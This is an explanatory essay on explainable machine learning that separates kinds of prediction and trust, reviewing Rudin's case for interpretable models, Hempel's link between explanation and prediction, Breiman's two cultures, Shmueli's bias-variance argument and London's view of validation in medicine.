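# Does Explainability Improve Prediction as Well as Trust in Machine Learning?

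## Three kinds of prediction and three meanings of trust

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that studies ways to show people why a machine-learning system produced a given output, or how it works in general. A machine-learning model is a mathematical rule a computer has fitted to past examples, such as one that turns the features of an apartment into a price. A person can read a short rule, but many modern models contain millions or billions of fitted numbers, and nobody can trace how they turn an input into an output. These are called black-box models, as are simple models whose owners keep the workings secret.

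People wanted explanations from software before today's black-box models existed. MYCIN, a 1970s research program that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Models that learn from data have no such rules to list. In the 2010s, public concern about bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring probably strengthened the demand for explanations.

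People give two main reasons for wanting explanations. They hope explanations will help users trust a system that deserves it and predict better. Researchers have meant at least three things by "predict better" and at least three by "trust", and much of the disagreement over explanations comes from switching between these meanings.

### What a person can receive

An explanation is information about why a model produced an output, or how it works in general, beyond the output itself. Suppose a model prices a two-bathroom apartment of 700 square feet at $620,000. The explanation could take any of these forms:

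| Kind of explanation | Example for the apartment |
|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Price = $100,000 + $120,000 per bathroom + $400 per square foot. |
| Feature attribution | Compared with the model's average output of $500,000, the bathrooms added $60,000 and the floor area $60,000. |
| Counterfactual explanation | The answer would change if the apartment had one bathroom: the output would be $500,000. |
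| Similar examples | The three past sales closest to this one, by the model's own measure, went for $590,000, $615,000 and $640,000. |
| Self-explanation | A language model adds to its answer: "I priced it above average because of the second bathroom and the extra space." |

An interpretable model is its own explanation, because a person can follow it from input to output. The other forms of explanation are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or the model itself produces them after training, so they can accompany a black box. Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

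A feature attribution also may not show how each feature affected the prediction. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, borrows an analogy from Rudin and co-authors in which an estate agent tells a buyer that the price of a house came from its roof and backyard, but not how either affected it, so the buyer still cannot price the house next door.

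### Why a claim has to name its goal

Lipton reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability and found several that have little to do with one another. Some researchers wanted users to trust a model. Others hoped to find causal hypotheses worth testing, as when a simple regression links thalidomide to birth defects. Some worried about whether a model would work in unfamiliar conditions, and others wanted to check decisions for discrimination. Still others wanted to give a human decision-maker more than a bare answer, for instance by showing a doctor similar cases alongside a diagnosis.

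According to Lipton, these motives all reflect a gap between a model's score on test data and what people care about when they use it. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should name an objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) similarly argue that an experiment's evaluation should match its claim. For example, a survey in which users say they like a heat map doesn't show whether it helps them predict anything better, which depends on what they are predicting.

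### Three errors in one sale

The apartment that the model priced at $620,000 sells for $600,000. Before seeing the model's output, a buyer guesses that it will be $640,000. After seeing it, she estimates that the apartment will sell for $610,000. The model's prediction of the sale price was off by $20,000, the buyer's guess of the model's output was off by $20,000, and her estimate of the sale price with the model's help was off by $10,000.

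The example follows the design of Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who took people through these steps for apartments in New York. Write *a* for the actual price, *m* for the model's output, *u<sub>m</sub>* for the person's guess at that output and *u<sub>a</sub>* for the person's final estimate of the price. Over many cases:

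- |*a* − *m*| measures predictive accuracy, or how well the model's outputs match the truth.
- |*m* − *u<sub>m</sub>*| measures simulatability, or how well an observer can predict the model's outputs.
- |*a* − *u<sub>a</sub>*| measures aided accuracy, or how well a person judges the truth after seeing the model's advice.

An explanation could change any one of these errors without changing the other two. If the buyer sees the pricing formula before she guesses the model's output, she can work out $620,000 exactly. Her error about the model falls to zero, but the model is no better and she may still estimate the price at $610,000. If she instead learns, after seeing the output, how much of it comes from the bathrooms, and she knows that the second bathroom is a converted cupboard, she may lower her own estimate to $600,000. Only her error about the price then changes. Or the explanation may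 go to the developer, who notices that the formula overvalues bathrooms and refits it, which lowers the output to $610,000 and halves the model's error. If the buyer's guess about the model falls by the same amount, to $630,000, and her own estimate stays the same, neither of her errors changes.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a sharper case. A model that answers yes-or-no questions is right half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation reveals that it does much better on some kinds of case than on others. Suppose it is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other half. A user who knows which half is which can follow the model on the first and reverse its answer on the second, and will be right 90% of the time, even though the model's own accuracy is still 50%.

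### Simulation, and the need for new cases

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so a person can learn to predict perfectly a model that is always wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a forward simulation test, in which people see an input and an explanation and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output". In their counterfactual version, people also see the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. Lipton used the word more strictly, for a model whose every calculation a person could work through by hand in a reasonable time.

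A raw score on such a test can mislead, because a buyer who knows the neighbourhood can guess a sensible model's output fairly well without an explanation. Simulatability gain is a better measure. It is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it, and it can be negative if the explanation misleads them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compute it for language models that answer questions about a passage. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a new question about the same passage, then predicts the model's answer to the new question, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Their observer was another language model, so the gains are evidence about what information an explanation contains, and only indirectly about whether people can use it.

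A self-explanation can support this sort of inference when it gives a reason that also applies to other cases. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human and gives the average human lifespan as about 80 years. A reader can infer from this how the model should answer the same question about a giant tortoise.

The tortoise matters because a test on the monkey question would only show that the reader remembers the answer. A model can likewise do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers measure predictive accuracy on cases held back from training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines generalisation as carrying rules found in training over to the new situations people are interested in. Held-out cases from the same source are not always new enough to test this.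 A classifier that recognises cars by the highway in the background will score well on more photographs of cars on highways, but may fail on a car in a field.

Not all experiments on explanations have met this standard. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) lists three earlier studies in which people predicted the model's outputs on the same cases they had seen explained. People in such a study may score well because they remember the outputs or because the explanations reveal them.

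### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations can be attached to a model and produce fluent reasons that have no connection with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false explanation, and suggest that this combination may be the worst of all.

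An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. Aided accuracy rises, though every highlight is false as an account of the model. The case is extreme, but any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of this effect. A rise in aided accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. Conversely, a printout of a billion fitted numbers is perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it.

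People cannot see what determined a model's output, so asking them whether an explanation is faithful tests only its plausibility. Researchers have to test the model instead, often by deleting the words that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Few explanations would pass every such test, because an explanation short enough to read has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

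### Three meanings of trust

Reported trust is the confidence in a system that people state in a questionnaire. Reliance is how often, or how far, they follow its advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that researchers should distinguish the two because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and they show how easily the two are confused. Lai and Tan found that certain explanations increased "trust", which they defined as the share of cases in which people followed the model. Cheng and co-authors, who measured "trust" with a survey scale, found that explanations did not change it. These results are compatible, despite appearances, because the first study measured reliance and the second measured reported trust. The studies also used different tasks, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

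For numerical judgements, a standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice, |*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>| / |*m* − *u*<sub>1</sub>|, where *u*<sub>1</sub> is the person's estimate before seeing the model's output *m*, and *u*<sub>2</sub> is the estimate after. If the buyer had started at $580,000 and moved to $610,000, her weight of advice would be 30,000/40,000, or 0.75, and her estimate would have improved. If she had started at $600,000, the right answer, moving to $610,000 would give a weight of 0.5 and make her estimate worse.

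Attitude and behaviour do differ in practice. In the first experiment of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a readable two-feature model reported more confidence in its outputs than people who saw an eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. This is weak evidence that readable models raise confidence, because the difference was small and disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. People can also rely on a system they rate poorly. Students in an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), called AI systems poor at mathematics but used them anyway, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning.

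Trust is calibrated when it is higher where the system is right and lower where it is wrong. Neither high reported trust nor high reliance is good in itself. Suppose a model predicts whether each of ten apartments will sell within a month, and it is right about eight. One agent follows the eight correct predictions, rejects the two wrong ones and gets all ten right. Another also follows eight predictions, but accepts both wrong ones and rejects two correct ones, and gets six right, fewer than the model alone. Their reliance is identical, and they might report the same trust on a questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and the second agent does both.

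Jacovi, Miller and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the system's actual quality caused it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Trust based on an attractive interface will not change. In practice, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how frequently users follow the system. Much of the evidence about calibrated trust is therefore about behaviour and doesn't establish what people believe.

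### The questions that follow

Researchers disagree about whether explaining and predicting are one goal or two. These distinctions divide the disagreement into questions that experiments can address. Are models that people can understand necessarily less accurate? Can developers use explanations to find a model's faults and build one that performs better on new cases? Do explanations help people predict what a model will do, and do a language model's explanations of its own behavior help in the same way? Do people who see a model's advice make better judgments when it comes with an explanation, and does this also hold for forecasts of future events? If explanations increase trust, do they increase it only when the model is right?

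## The view that explaining and predicting go together

Philosophers of science linked explaining to predicting long before machine learning existed. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that the same argument can both explain an event and predict it. Its premises are general laws and the conditions that held before or during the event. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops briefly because the glass heats and expands before it does, leaving more room in the tube. The mercury then rises because it expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knows how glass and mercury respond to heat, and that the thermometer is going into hot water, can deduce both the drop and the rise.

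Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. The same analysis applies to predictions. An explanation starts with a known event and finds the premises afterwards, while a prediction starts with the premises. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless its premises, "if taken account of in time, could have served as a basis for predicting" the event.

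Many everyday explanations fail this test. Someone may say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. The explanation contains no law about burst tyres and leaves out most of the conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that, at best, some incomplete explanations point to a correlation and suggest where to look for the rest of the explanation.

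By this standard, the pricing formula for the two-bathroom apartment completely explains the model's output. The formula is the law, the bathrooms and floor area are the conditions, and anyone can deduce the $620,000 output from them. The feature attribution is more like the burst tyre explanation, because a buyer can't use it to work out the output for a different apartment. But the formula is a law only of the model, so how well it predicts sale prices depends on the model's accuracy.

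### Prediction as a check on explanation

By the late 1960s, most philosophers had abandoned the strict thesis because of counterexamples. When Hempel reprinted the paper in 1965, he cut a paragraph in which he and Oppenheim had traced the importance of scientific explanation to its "potential predictive force". Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, argues that philosophers gave up too much. She accepts that a good explanation may not have let anyone predict the event it explains, but thinks it should help people make new, testable predictions.

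Douglas argues that people need explanations because their minds are limited. A being that could already predict everything might have no use for them, but people need them to organise a complicated world well enough to see what a theory implies in a new situation. Feeling that one understands something is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because hindsight and overconfidence can produce the same feeling. Testing a prediction is a better check. Astronomers traced Uranus's departure from the path that Newton's laws implied to an unseen planet, Neptune, and Mercury's to a fault in the laws themselves. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots makes no testable predictions, so Douglas doesn't count it as a scientific explanation.

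Douglas also gives more weight to evidence that a theory predicted than to evidence its author already had, since an author who knows the evidence can adjust the theory to fit it. Machine-learning developers hold back test cases for much the same reason. Magnus and Douglas (2013), in *State of the field*, concede that scientists could in principle rule out such adjustment in other ways, but argue that they rarely can in practice. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) argues more bluntly that treating predictive capacity as a minor part of an explanation's value contradicts centuries of scientific practice.

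Developers can apply the same cycle of explaining, predicting and checking to a model. A developer who reads that each bathroom adds $120,000 to the model's price estimate can predict that the model will overprice small apartments with several bathrooms, then check this against past sales.

### Readable models and their errors

In the influential paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She attributes the supposed conflict partly to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset. In practice, developers fit a model, study the results, correct the data and fit it again. What they learn from an interpretable model may improve the next version more than changing the algorithm would.

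Rudin's (2025) main example in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data was messy and included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. But power engineers could read the regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem. Rudin concludes: "Interpretability had led to more overall accuracy." This is her own account of one project, and she calls the improvement significant without giving a figure. There was also no comparison team that had only black boxes, so it is hard to know how many of the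 errors the engineers would have found anyway.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, write that "understandable models have understandable flaws". In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they can see what is wrong with it. With standard software, addressing each complaint means setting up and solving a new optimisation problem. Rudin and colleagues would rather compute all the good models of a simple type at once and let users choose. For one dataset of criminal records, their software listed the 1,365 best short decision trees, which a user can browse for one that agrees with what she knows about the subject.

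A readable model may also help the person who has to make the decision. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors but not the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She contrasts it with a model of three rules, about equally accurate on data from one Florida county, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

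- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

A judge can see at once that the current crime plays no part in these rules, and can allow for it.

Rudin doesn't extend her case to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when. Developers also have to troubleshoot two models. She wants interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, which makes sense only if they can be about as accurate.

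### The Rashomon-set argument

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. On loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO, several kinds of model predicted defaults about equally well but relied on different information. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, the loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by 18% for a black box made of many decision trees but by only 1% for an interpretable model.

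Breiman also thought that accurate prediction generally required complex models. Rudin argues that Breiman's own observation undermines this, because if there are many good models, some are probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the argument precise. Let *F* be the family of models a developer is considering, and let *L*(*f*) be the loss of a model *f*, which measures its errors on the training data. If *f*\* is the model with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

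{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* },

where *θ* is a small margin that the developer chooses. If the best model gets 27% of cases wrong and *θ* is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that gets 28% or fewer wrong.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose each model in the family multiplies an apartment's floor area by a rate per square foot, and call a rate simple if it is a multiple of $50. Any unbroken range of rates at least $50 wide must then contain a simple one, but a narrower range may not. If all the rates from $360 to $480 fit past sales about equally well, the Rashomon set contains two simple rates, $400 and $450. If only the rates from $410 to $440 fit well, it contains none.

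The general argument has the same steps:

1. Assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance *δ* of it, as every rate had a simple one within $25.
2. Take a good complex model and draw a ball of radius *δ* around it, containing all the models within that distance.
3. If the whole ball fits inside the Rashomon set, the simple model in the ball is in the set too, so its loss is within the margin.
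4. If several balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least that many simple models. A larger set usually has room for more balls.

The argument depends on the closeness assumption in the first step. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable for decision trees, because short trees can approximate deeper ones. Semenova and colleagues also require a smooth loss, so that similar models make similar errors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the assumptions as weak. Even when they hold, a large set could consist of pieces too thin to contain a ball, so size alone makes a simple model likely but not certain.

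Rudin expects Rashomon sets to be large when the data are noisy, meaning that the features don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one loses a job. A complex model can fit such accidents in the training data, but then it does worse on new cases. A developer who notices this will switch to a simpler family of models, where a larger share of the models do nearly as well as the best one. Photographs don't have this kind of noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, but says they have made no progress on many noisy problems.

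In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) object that some subjects contain patterns too complex for any simple model to learn. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language, with poor results, and performance improved greatly once networks learned their own features. Language is also hard to classify under Rudin's division between noisy and noiseless problems. The preceding words rarely determine the next one, yet large networks predict it much better than simple models do. The closeness assumption probably fails here, since no short rule behaves much like a large language model. The Rashomon argument is therefore most convincing for noisy outcomes and tables of meaningful features, such as records of loans or arrests.

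Developers can't measure the Rashomon set, the set of models that would do well on all future cases, but they can look for indirect signs of its size. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the set may be large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. The search can be hard. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin points out that he was grading CART, a 1984 tree-building method that doesn't look for the best possible tree. Newer programs can find short, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

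The argument also doesn't show that a simple explanation can reproduce an existing black box. Whether a borrower defaults partly depends on luck, but a fixed model usually gives the same output for the same borrower. When the outputs have no noise, Rudin and colleagues expect a simple imitation of the model to lose accuracy.

### Predicting the model itself

Some researchers connect explaining with predicting in another way, by asking whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test, people see an input and an explanation and try to give the model's output. This comes close to applying Hempel and Oppenheim's standard to a model. If people still can't work out the output, the explanation has left out something they needed.

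Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the idea to language models that explain their own answers. They hold that a faithful explanation should reveal criteria that the model also applies to similar questions, so reading it should help an observer predict the model's answers to them. Suppose a model assesses two patients who differ only in age and diagnoses heart disease in only one. Age must have mattered, so a faithful explanation should mention it, and a reader of that explanation would have a better chance of predicting the second answer. In their experiment, self-explanations from all 18 models tested helped other language models make such predictions.

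The new input has to be close to the old one. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. An observer then has to predict whether the model's output will be that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction would be little evidence about the quality of the explanation.

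An explanation can also pass a prediction test without being faithful. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in her data. An explanation that cites race could match the model's outputs fairly well, though the model never uses race. It would help an observer predict the outputs for randomly chosen defendants, but it would fail for two defendants who differ only in race, because the model treats them identically. A prediction test therefore needs cases where the stated reason and the features that usually accompany it don't vary together. Mayne and colleagues use real cases that differ in no more than two features, which makes such false reasons easier to catch.

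### What the view commits its holders to

If the whole view is right, interpretable models should predict new cases about as well as black boxes, at least where outcomes are noisy and the features are meaningful. Developers who can inspect their model should end up with a more accurate one than developers who can't. People who see an explanation should also get better at predicting the model's outputs on cases they haven't seen.

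Some of these claims can be true without the others, and their defenders don't all make the same ones. Rudin expects the benefits to come from interpretable models and distrusts explanations of black boxes. Mayne and colleagues find useful information in the explanations that black boxes generate of themselves, and their argument doesn't depend on those explanations making the models more accurate.

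The view also implies that trust should follow from what people learn about the model. Rudin argues that people can't trust a black box if they can't tell which of its explanations are wrong. Someone who can inspect a model and foresee its outputs can better judge whether to trust it. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, say that interpretable models should "enable informed trust decisions rather than promoting automatic trust or distrust". Explanations that work this way should lower people's trust in a bad model as well as raise it in a good one.

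## The view that explanation and prediction are separate goals

Hempel claimed that explanations and predictions share one logical form. Philosophers who rejected this claim gave examples of prediction without explanation and of explanation without prediction. The usual example of the first is a barometer. A sharp fall in its reading often comes before a storm, so people can use it to forecast one, but the fall doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, so holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

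In 1959, Michael Scriven gave an example of explanation without prediction. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Once a patient has paresis, a doctor can explain it by pointing to the syphilis, but she could not have predicted it. If a quarter of untreated patients develop paresis, a doctor who predicts that each patient won't develop it is right three times out of four.

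Hempel answered that syphilis doesn't adequately explain paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning a lottery, although only ticket-holders can win. His answer saves the thesis, but only by denying that doctors have explained a disease when they name its cause. Douglas defends a looser link between explanation and prediction, which fits both cases better. Knowing that syphilis causes paresis lets us predict that early treatment of syphilis will prevent paresis, and someone who knows why barometers fall won't expect a storm when the reading drops on the way up a mountain.

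Like the barometer, many machine-learning models predict an outcome from whatever correlates with it, whether or not that is a cause. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a hospital model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. A faithful explanation would show a doctor that the model used the test result, but not why patients come back or what she could do about it. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* likewise notes that feature attributions don't by themselves identify a cause or an effective treatment.

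### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, brought a version of this dispute into statistics. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes, and said that people analyse data both to predict future outcomes and to learn how nature connects them to the inputs. He described two cultures that pursue these goals differently. Statisticians in the data modelling culture assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and estimate the weights. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

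Breiman complained that the first culture's conclusions describe the model and may not describe nature. In one study of whether a university paid women less, a statistician fitted a weighted sum of 25 measures of academic performance, plus gender, to staff salaries. The weight on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. According to Breiman, researchers in that period published hundreds or perhaps thousands of articles based on such weights and paid little attention to whether the assumed form could have produced the data.

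He illustrated the alternative with records of 155 hepatitis patients, each with 19 features. Of these patients, 32 had died, so predicting that everyone would survive would give an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the readable method that many doctors prefer, misclassified 17.4% of patients not used to fit it. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown with some randomness, misclassified 12.3%.

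The two methods also gave different results for which features mattered most. Features 7 and 11 stood out in the regression's weights, but a regression that used only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than assuming that everyone survives. To find out which features the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of each one in turn and measured how much the errors increased. Features 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest that used either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time. A doctor who relied on the regression for an explanation would have concentrated on the wrong features.

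This is one small dataset, and the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients. But the example shows how a readable model that predicts badly can mislead people about the world. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

Breiman therefore only partly supports the view that explanation and prediction are separate goals. He thought that readable models usually predict less accurately, which Rudin disputes. But he also wrote that the goal "is not interpretability, but accurate information", and he thought that a model that predicts better gives more reliable information about nature. He concluded that anyone who wants to understand the world should start with prediction.

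The barometer is a problem for this position because a feature can be very informative without being a cause. Judea Pearl (2020) recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* that he first thought Breiman was separating models that describe data from models of the process that generates the data, and that he was unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction. Features 12 and 17 were so closely correlated that either could stand in for the other, and a doctor can't learn from the forest whether changing either would save a patient.

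### Why a false model can predict better than the true one

Breiman's examples compare methods. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) makes the more basic argument that a model can be exactly right about the world and still predict worse than one that is wrong.

Shmueli uses "explaining" to mean testing a theory about causes, so her "explanatory model" is a model of the world and may or may not be easy to read. She gives several reasons why the best model for this purpose may predict poorly. One is that an explanatory variable may not be known when the forecast is made. The price of oil may help explain air fares in the same month, but using it to forecast next month's fares requires forecasting the price of oil first. Another is that explanatory information may add nothing to what the data already contain. In a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films, one of the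 leading teams tried adding details such as actors and directors. The team thought these details explained some of the customers' behaviour, but found that they did not improve the accuracy of its well-tuned models. Knowing which films a customer had chosen to rate did improve accuracy, whatever the ratings were.

Her central reason is mathematical. Suppose the outcome for a new case with features *x* is

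*Y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*,

where *f* is the true relationship and *ε* is noise that averages zero. A researcher fits a model *g* to a sample of past cases. A different sample would have given a slightly different *g*, so let *ḡ* be the average of *g* over all the samples she might have drawn. Her error on the new case then has three parts:

*Y* − *g* = *ε* + (*f* − *ḡ*) + (*ḡ* − *g*).

To get the expected squared error, square both sides and take the average. The products of different parts average zero, because the new case's noise has nothing to do with the old sample and *g* is equally likely to err above or below its own average in the sense that the deviations cancel. This leaves

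expected squared error = Var(*ε*) + (*f* − *ḡ*)² + Var(*g*).

The first term is noise, which no model can predict. The second is squared bias, which measures how far the model would be from the truth on average over many samples. The third is estimation variance, which measures how much the fitted model changes from one sample to another. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while one who wants to predict should minimise the sum of squared bias and variance, and may do better by accepting some bias.

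For example, suppose that an apartment's price, in tens of thousands of dollars above or below the average, depends on its floor area and its height above the street. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The noise has a variance of 4, so it typically moves a price by about $20,000. A developer has data on 50 past sales and knows that both features matter. She can fit a model with both features, which has the true form, or one that leaves out height.

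Each coefficient she estimates adds 4/50 = 0.08 to the variance of her predictions. If she leaves out height, she saves 0.08 in variance but adds the square of its true coefficient in bias:

| True coefficient of height | Features in the model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Area and height | 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| 0.2 | Area only | 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 4.12 |
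| 0.4 | Area and height | 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| 0.4 | Area only | 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 4.24 |

The false model predicts better if the true coefficient is 0.2. Leaving out height is the same as setting its coefficient to zero, which is off by 0.2, while an estimate from 50 sales is typically off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.08). If the true coefficient is 0.4, setting it to zero is off by more than the estimate typically is, so the true model predicts better.

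Breiman's hepatitis data may contain a real case of this. Logistic regression using only feature 12 misclassified 15.7% of patients, fewer than it did using all 19 features. However, Breiman had chosen that feature using the same patients, so 15.7% may understate the true error rate.

In the apartment example, the simpler model predicts better when the coefficient is small. Shmueli's argument therefore does not support the idea that people must accept a black box to get accurate predictions. If anything, it fits Rudin's claim that simple models do well on noisy data. The argument distinguishes a model's accuracy from its truth about the world. A buyer who read the simpler model would understand exactly how it priced apartments, but if she took it as an account of the housing market, she would wrongly conclude that height does not affect price.

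The conflict also depends on how much data there is. With 200 sales instead of 50, each coefficient would add only 0.02 to the variance, and the true model would predict better even with a coefficient of 0.2. At that coefficient, the two models would predict equally well with 100 sales. According to Shmueli, a false model is most likely to predict better when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are small or the features are highly correlated. The gain can also be small. Leaving out height reduced the expected squared error by only about 1%, because most of the error was noise.

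Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions, and expects most models to have some of each. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly had the planets moving round the earth, but its predictions were good enough for navigators to use. Darwin's theory of evolution explains a great deal, though its predictive accuracy can't be measured in the usual way. Shmueli wants researchers, including those who study causes, to report both qualities, because many infer one from the other. When she and a colleague searched 1,072 articles in two leading information-systems journals, they found 52 empirical articles that claimed to predict something, of which only seven had done so properly.

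### Validation as the ground for trust in medicine

If a model can be accurate without being a true or readable account of anything, people may not need an explanation to trust it. London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because patients who take them get better.

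London also thinks that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers hoped to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They ended the trial early because more of these people developed cancer than in the comparison group.

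He therefore wants regulators to treat a medical model somewhat like a drug. They would approve it for a specific task, on evidence that it performs that task accurately in varied settings, and hospitals would first compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. He accepts that a less accurate model might have other benefits, but he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of those benefits.

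Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about post-hoc explanations. People hope these explanations will make doctors trust a model, show how it reached a decision and reduce bias. Ghassemi and her co-authors think current methods are unlikely to do any of this reliably for an individual patient, and they recommend thorough validation instead. According to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, developers often use post-hoc explanations to restore confidence in a model that is struggling with unfamiliar patients, but the explanations are unstable and may not match the model's reasoning. Adding an explanation also doesn't change what the model does. The black box "remains the basis" for the decisions, as Boris Babic and co-authors put it in HealthExec's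 *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

The objection to explanations does not cover every use of them. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An explanation that shows a model using the wrong part of a scan is useful to a developer, even if it would give a doctor no good reason to accept a diagnosis.

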